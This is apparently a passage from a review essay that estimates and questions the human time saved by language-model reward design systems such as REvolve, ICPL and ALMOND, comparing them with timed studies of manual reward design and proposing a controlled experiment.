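REvolve, which collects pairwise votes on videos, and ICPL, in which one person picks the best and worst of six, place very different demands on people. Hazra and colleagues had ten evaluators each judge 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second videos in each of seven rounds, so the total viewing time is

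$$10 \times 20 \times 7 \times (60 \text{ to } 80 \text{ s}) = 84{,}000 \text{ to } 112{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 23 \text{ to } 31 \text{ hours}$$

This is 20 to 27 minutes per evaluator per round, or three to four working days in total. If evaluators watched both videos of a pair at once, it would take half as long. Ticking the checkboxes would add some time.

Yu and colleagues don't give the length of their videos. If the videos were as long as REvolve's, watching 30 of them and then the five winners again would take 18 to 23 minutes.

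| | REvolve (driving) | ICPL |
|---|---|---|
| People judging | 10 per round | 1 |
| Comparisons | 1,400 | 49 |
| Viewing time | 23–31 hours | About 20 minutes |
| Policies trained | 112 | 30 |
| Training time | 350 hours on 16 GPUs | Under 24 hours on one A100 machine |

Most of the time in both REvolve and ICPL is spent waiting. REvolve's driving search needs about 50 hours of training per round, so seven rounds take over two weeks even if the evaluators respond immediately. Its humanoid and robot hand searches take about 24 hours per round, or a week in total. An ICPL volunteer works for only a few minutes per round, then waits several hours for the next videos. Yu and colleagues suggest training a single agent continuously while the reward function changes, which could shorten the wait, but they haven't tested this.

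Later systems still need repeated training. *RF-Agent* (2026) describes a new way to search for reward code and states that it shares this need with Eureka and REvolve. In the Gran Turismo study, a full training run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues cut the runs inside their loop to a fifth of that length, so each would still take about two days.

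They also reduced human judging to one comment per round. GPT-4.1 compares the policies using videos and recorded data, and a person comments only on the winner. They argue that having people judge every policy would largely defeat the purpose of an automatic search. One of the researchers wrote all the comments, so it's unclear how much effort this would take someone who didn't build the system.

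### Savings against different baselines

ICPL's best-known saving is a thirtyfold reduction in queries compared with preference learning. This figure probably comes from dividing 1,500 queries, one of the larger budgets in the experiment, by ICPL's 49. It is not a comparison with an expert who writes a reward function by hand, or a measure of hours of human work.

The time per query also varies widely. In OpenAI's backflip experiment, a person made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, or less than four seconds each. At that speed, 1,500 comparisons would take at most 100 minutes. If ICPL takes the estimated 20 minutes, its thirtyfold saving in queries would be about a fivefold saving in viewing time. This probably understates ICPL's advantage, because the preference learning methods still performed worse with 1,500 queries.

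Hazra and colleagues likewise claim that REvolve needs far less data than learning a reward model from human preferences. They compare its 1,400 judgements with a video-classification dataset of 650,000 clips and a driving dataset of more than 1,000 recorded hours, but neither dataset consists of people's preferences between policies. In its experiment, OpenAI did learn a reward from preferences, using fewer comparisons than REvolve, though for a much simpler task.

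ICPL's human-like jump experiment compares human effort more directly. The volunteer who guided the search had 36 videos to judge, a fifth as many as in the search without guidance, and most viewers still preferred the guided jump. This suggests that early feedback can reduce later judging, but the comparison is only between two ways of using a language model.

### Equal scores do not measure time

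Many claims about saving effort are based on how well the resulting policies perform. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4's rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. The survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that this kind of reward design reduces human engineering effort and produces rewards that match or surpass those of experts. But matching or surpassing experts' rewards isn't evidence of saved effort unless we know how long the experts spent on theirs, which could have been an afternoon or a month.

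The Gran Turismo study used GT Sophy, an agent that beats top human players, as its comparison. Reinforcement learning experts and game designers had refined its reward function over time. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues say their system can replace "countless hours" of such work but do not estimate how many.

The expert reward for REvolve's driving task may have taken much less work. It has four components based on published practice: staying near the planned path, keeping to the right speed, keeping a safe distance and steering smoothly. Hazra and colleagues searched automatically for good weights and list 17 combinations. The best scored 0.653 on their fitness function, and equal weights scored 0.603.

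The REvolve paper doesn't report how long it took to write the four components, but it could easily have taken less than the 23 to 31 hours that people needed to watch REvolve's videos. If so, REvolve produced better driving but didn't save any human effort.

People may also have to repeat some of the work in a new setting. Hazra and colleagues used the best reward from REvolve to train a new policy in heavier traffic. The policy lasted an average of 135 of 1,000 steps, compared with 71 for the expert reward. They suggest that the agent's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars. A better reward function might not fix that, but someone would still have to investigate the cause.

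### A timed study of manual design

The best timing data come from the 2018 study by Ratner and colleagues, which compared designing one reward for all environments with designing a separate reward for each. An algorithm combined the separate designs. With $\tilde w_i$ for the weights a person chose in environment $M_i$ and $w^*$ for the unknown true weights, it calculated

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N) \propto P(w^*) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^*, M_i)$$

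Each factor in the product is large if the person's weights produce behaviour in $M_i$ that would also earn a high reward under $w^*$. The robot then plans with the average of the plausible weights. He and Dragan later used the same assumption about designers to choose new test environments.

In the two main experiments, designing rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average. It also narrowed the gap between the robot's true reward and the best possible true reward in new environments by 69.8%. In the grid world, every participant used the separate method first, so practice should have helped the slower method, which they used second.

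The saving shrank when Ratner and colleagues varied the task. Across their follow-up experiments, designing a reward separately for each environment took only 25.7% less time than designing one reward for all of them. The saving was significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. Even a carefully measured saving on one reward design task may therefore not apply to another.

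More recent studies of manual design measure narrower parts of the work. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recorded how long practitioners took to choose between finished reward functions, and several practitioners called the process slow and tedious. Muslimani and colleagues called the work labour-intensive and counted how often people changed the weights for Lunar Lander, but they don't report how long the work took.

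### One expert against a language model

The closest direct comparison is in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025), from the game company Electronic Arts and KTH in Stockholm. A human expert and OpenAI's o3 each tuned four reward weights for a car that had to complete laps quickly without leaving the track. Neither could watch the car, but after each round both received the same kind of text summary, with the weights they had tried and statistics such as average speed.

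The table shows the share of test runs in which the car completed a lap. The expert's weights come from a prompt printed in the paper. The prompt's results match the expert's for five of the six versions.

| Version | Expert's weight for leaving the track | Expert | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | −1 | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| Revision 1 | −1 | 13.6% | 73.6% |
| Revision 2 | −10 | 66.0% | 62.0% |
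| Revision 3 | −20 | 86.8% | 72.4% |
| Revision 4 | −50 | 93.6% | 76.8% |
| Revision 5 | −100 | 26.0% | 80.4% |

o3 was far ahead after one revision. The expert needed two more rounds to pass that result but then reached a higher peak. If each round takes days of training, the model's faster start could save a lot of waiting. But for the best possible driver, the expert's fourth revision was the better choice.

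Afonso and colleagues counted rounds but did not time the expert. The expert added a reward for following the track in the first revision, then changed only the penalty for leaving the track in each of the remaining four. Reading a short summary and changing one number probably takes minutes, so the model saved little working time in each round. Its main advantage is that a game designer can use it without a reinforcement learning expert. Someone still had to write the four reward components, describe them in the prompt and choose the statistics.

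The expert's final drop also looks worse than it was, because the same weights could produce very different results from one training run to the next. Each version went through five training runs, with 50 test laps per run. The published average and standard deviation for the last version are possible only if one run completed all 50 laps, one completed 15 and three completed none. With one expert, one language model and one track, the study can't show whether experts or language models are better at this work in general.

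### From 48 hours to 4.5

In *From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe ALMOND, a system they built to turn requests, such as one for uninterrupted video in the Arctic, into reward functions for controlling a satellite network. They report that it reduces the human effort per request from 48 hours to 4.5.

The paper doesn't say whose work these figures measure or how anyone recorded the time. It also says manual design takes "one to two days", so the 48 hours may be two full days, nights included. At eight working hours per day, one to two days would be 8 to 16 hours, and the saving would be 1.8-fold to 3.6-fold. The 4.5 hours include automatic checks and at least one test in the simulator, so some of that time may not be human work either.

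Neither figure seems to include setup. For each request, ALMOND's language model only chooses weights for three ready-made components: reliability, delay and power use. People first had to write these components and build a simulator of 350 satellites. If setup takes $S$ hours and each request takes $h_m$ hours by hand and $h_l$ hours with the language model, the system saves time overall once the number of requests $n$ satisfies

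$$n > \frac{S}{h_m - h_l}$$

Suppose setup takes 400 hours. With the published figures, each request saves 43.5 hours, so the total time saved exceeds the setup time with the tenth request. If manual design really takes 12 hours, each request saves 7.5 hours, and it takes 54 requests to make up the setup time. A team that needs a single reward function could easily spend more time on setup than it saves. Setup takes less time if the simulator already exists, and manual design would need a simulator as well.

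### An experiment that would measure the saving

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes an experiment whose measures include design time. It would compare expert-written rewards with rewards from a language model, with and without automatic refinement, on tasks where several agents have to coordinate. The paper predicts that the language model would cut design time about tenfold. However, the expert rewards would come from published benchmarks, so it may be impossible to find out how long they took to design. The experiment would also measure human work in hours and the language model's work in requests, which aren't directly comparable. It has no condition in which a person corrects the reward code.

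A better experiment would randomly assign people with similar experience to write a reward function by hand or to correct one written by a language model. Everyone would use the same simulator, have the same limit on training runs and stop when they were satisfied with the policy. Software would record the time they spent reading, writing and watching separately from the time they spent waiting. The researchers would also time their own setup and report which parts of it each group needed.

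Other people would then judge the final policies, run from new starting positions, without knowing how each reward was designed. This check is needed because people might finish sooner by accepting a worse policy. The experiment should also include rewards that the language model wrote and revised without human help, to test whether the corrections were worth the time. The task should be something like walking with a natural gait, since an automatic loop can handle a task with an exact score.

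Training time is the main obstacle, as it was in the study by Muslimani and colleagues. A simple environment like Hungry-Thirsty, where a training run takes minutes, would shorten the wait. A planner like the one Liang and colleagues used would remove most of it, but the results might not apply to reinforcement learning.

The experiment wouldn't need many people to detect a large saving. Suppose 95% of participants take between a quarter and four times the typical time. With about 17 people in each of two groups, the experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a method that halves the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, so recruiting 34 should be possible.
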